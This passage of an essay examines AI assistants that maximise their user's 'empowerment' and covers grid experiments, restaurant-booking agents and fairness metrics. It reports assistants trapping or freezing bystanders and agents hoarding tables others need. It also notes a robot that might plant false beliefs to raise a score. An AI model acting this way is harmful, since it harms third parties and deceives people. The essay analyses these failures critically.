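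The two assistants differed most when they could freeze the bystander. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-directed assistant froze her because it treated her movements as interference. The other assistant estimated the user's empowerment by assuming the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to stop her. The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly, but it shows that an assistant that knows exactly what its user wants can do more harm to others than one that tries to keep the user's options open.

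### How far the grid results go

The assistants disempowered bystanders in several ways. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's target and then stood on the target itself. In another layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left her there because its user never needed that corner.

The second case depends heavily on which reference assistant is used for comparison. Yang and colleagues' reference assistant acted at random, so it could move boxes and free a trapped bystander by accident. An assistant that ignores her then counts as disempowering her, although she would have been just as stuck with no assistant. A reference assistant that stood still might well have produced lower rates of disempowerment.

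The layouts weren't typical of anything outside the experiment either. The program that generated them placed the user where boxes could trap her and was designed to keep the other boxes out of the bystander's way. The range of 27 to 96 per cent therefore describes these puzzles and can't be used to estimate how often booking assistants harm other customers.

The bystander had no agent of her own. She followed a fixed route-planning program and didn't adapt to what the assistant did. If an assistant kept blocking a real person, she might start earlier, complain or get an assistant herself. The results are therefore more relevant to a period when only some people have agents than to one when everybody does.

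### When everyone's agent does the same

Salge and colleagues describe earlier work by Philippe Capdepuy and others on several agents that each maximise their own empowerment in a shared environment. In some settings, one agent could gain empowerment only if another lost it. In others, selfish behaviour left all the agents with high empowerment, and some settled into a balance similar to the equilibria of game theory.

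In one of Capdepuy's simulations, agents could sense how many others were nearby in each direction. An agent had nothing to sense when it was alone and couldn't move when it was in a crowd. Agents evolved to maximise their own empowerment formed orderly structures without being told to cooperate.

Bookings leave less room for such good results, because tables are rival goods. If A and B have equally fast agents, each might get four of the eight tables, which is also the split with the highest total shown above. But if there are eight diners, two fast agents that take four tables each would leave the other six people with nothing, even though there are enough tables for everyone.

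The philosopher G. A. Cohen described a case that helps explain what goes wrong. Ten people are in a locked room with one heavy key. Any of them can pick it up and leave, but the door will let only one person out. If nobody tries, each person is free to leave, because the others wouldn't stop her. But they aren't free to leave together, because once one person left, the other nine would be locked in.

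Cohen used the room to argue that under capitalism a single worker may be able to escape wage labour, perhaps by starting a business, while workers as a group can't. *Are Workers Forced to Work?* (Ehring, 2020) describes this as a difference between the distributive and collective senses of the claim that workers are forced to sell their labour.

The difference can also be measured in bits. If the other nine people stand still, each person in the room can leave or stay, which gives her 1 bit. The group can bring about only 11 outcomes, because either nobody leaves or exactly one of the ten does, so it has log₂ 11, or about 3.46 bits. Adding up the individual figures counts the same key ten times and gives 10 bits, which would require 1,024 possible combinations of people leaving and staying.

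A thousand fans' agents could make the same mistake about 100 concert seats. Each could tell its user that she can get a seat, and each would be right if the other 999 fans did nothing. In Cohen's locked room of ten people, faster agents would help people reach the key sooner, but still only one person could leave. A second key, usable by a second person, would raise the number of possible outcomes from 11 to 56. Extra seats or driving test slots likewise increase what people can do as a group.

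### Giving weight to other people's options

A developer could make an agent count other people's empowerment as well as its user's. Suppose A's agent multiplies B's bits by a weight and adds them to A's. With any weight above 0.17, it leaves B at least one of the eight tables, and with a weight of 1 it leaves her four. Even a small weight on other people's empowerment can therefore prevent the worst hoarding.

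It helps much less when there is real scarcity. If only one table is left and both A and B want it, A gains 1 bit by getting it and B loses 1 bit. An agent that gives B less weight than A still takes the table for A. With equal weights, it has no reason to prefer either person.

Yang and colleagues also simulated an assistant that gave equal weight to the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In the 106 layouts where an assistant working only for the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander, this change improved the bystander's position in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached her goals less often, and the bystander reached hers more often. The researchers leave open whose interests the assistant should serve. They also point out that the assistant would need to know what each bystander can do, which is unrealistic in a crowd.

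An assistant that maximised the sum of everyone's bits would also assign a seat to someone immediately rather than leave ten people waiting for a lottery. Ten people who each have a 10 per cent chance of the seat have about 0.55 bits in total, while one person who can have it for certain has a full bit. Maximising the total does not require the assistant to choose that person fairly.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a total that gives more weight to people with few options. Their measure of a person's power, *I*, is based on how reliably she can achieve a range of possible goals. If she can choose among *k* goals with certainty, it equals log₂ *k*, as empowerment does. They combine everyone's power as

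*P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−*ξI*),

where the sum is over people and *ξ* sets how much inequality matters. With *ξ* = 1, leaving B no tables gives a score of −0.15. Leaving her one raises it to 0.68, and an equal split gives 1.32. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) had already called for this kind of inequality aversion, to keep a robot from concentrating power in a few people's hands.

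A high value of *ξ* strongly protects people's last options. If *ξ* is 3, no gain to seven other people who started with 1 bit each, however large, can justify taking away someone's only bit. Heitzig and Potham accept that this may look extreme but compare it to the idea that everyone has some minimal rights.

They also show that more options aren't always better. People make mistakes when choosing from a long menu, so the formula stops adding choices at some point. For someone who chooses fairly well but not perfectly, the best number might be about six. An agent that took this into account would have less reason to hold 50 tables for one dinner.

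This work is still theoretical and concerns one robot that serves many people, so it may describe a booking company's own system better than a diner's personal assistant. Heitzig and Potham also warn that their robot might give people false beliefs about one another if that increased the total. For example, a booking system might exaggerate the demand for Saturday to move diners to Sunday. Most diners would presumably object, even if more of them got tables.

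### Limits on what an agent may hold

A limit on holdings can prevent hoarding without changing what any agent tries to maximise. Suppose each diner can reserve only one of the eight tables. A chooses first and can take any table or stay home, so she still has 3.17 bits when she chooses. B can then take any of the other seven or stay home, which gives her 3 bits. Both have more choice than they would if their agents held four tables each.

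A gives up only the ability to decide later. This can matter if she's waiting for a babysitter or a train, but B shouldn't have to go without a table so that A can wait until six o'clock to decide. A restaurant could let A change her booking for free whenever another table is available, which would restore some of that flexibility.

However, the limit would have to cover overlapping bookings, or A's agent could hold tables at eight restaurants for the same evening. As with tickets sold by several companies, this would require a shared record, and many people wouldn't want one of their evenings to exist. A fee that rises with each overlapping booking on the same platform would be less intrusive, but an agent could avoid it by using several platforms.

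### Leaving fairness to the booking rule

The restaurant could also make the booking rule fair and let each agent favour its user as much as the user likes. In a lottery with one entry per person, for example, A's agent can do its best for A without taking away B's equal chance. Neither agent has to estimate how many options the other person has, and a diner without an agent can enter too.

Maximising the user's own options seems the best approach for most scarce slots, because it doesn't rely on other people's agents giving way. An agent that gives way when others don't may simply leave them the slot. The crowded bar game also suggested that users would have little reason to choose such an agent.

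But someone has to be willing to set the rule, and a restaurant that fills its tables anyway may not bother. Some shared resources also have no booking system. Yang and colleagues mention a nurse's robot that gets in a patient's way. A hospital can't run a lottery every time two people need the same part of a corridor, so the robot itself has to take the patient into account.

### Loyalty to the user

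There is a strong case that an agent should serve only its user. If a buyer hires someone to find her a flat, she doesn't expect him to step aside because another buyer seems to need it more. She may have told him her income, her health problems or how desperate she is, which she could hardly do if he might use it against her. An agent also has far more information about its user than about her competitors, so weighing everyone's needs would often involve guesswork.

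It's also unclear who would choose the weights. A company that told its agents to consider other people could use that as an excuse to steer users towards whatever paid it most. A user might never find out that her agent had given up a table, or why.

Loyalty has limits for human agents too. A man who goes ahead to find seats for his wife may take the best one he can, but he shouldn't spread coats over eight chairs. Doing it for her is no excuse, because she wouldn't be entitled to do it herself. Myers and colleagues note that reversing their objective would produce an agent that reduces someone's empowerment, and that people could use such an agent against political opponents. Few people would accept the agent's loyalty to its user as a defence for that use.

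An agent can therefore be loyal to its user even if some ways of helping her are off limits. It seems reasonable for the agent to compete hard, within the restaurant's rules, for a table she wants. Holding seven more that she won't use is much harder to defend, because they do very little for her and may leave other people without a table that evening. To avoid this, the agent only needs to know which tables she might still use, so it doesn't have to compare her needs with a stranger's.

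Maximising a user's options isn't always loyal to her either. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child and then has fewer choices of holiday destination. They don't want an assistant to hinder the family from having a child in order to preserve those choices. People often want to commit themselves, and an agent that kept every option open would resemble the copilot that hovered and wouldn't land. Once A has decided where to eat, a loyal agent should book that table and release the rest.
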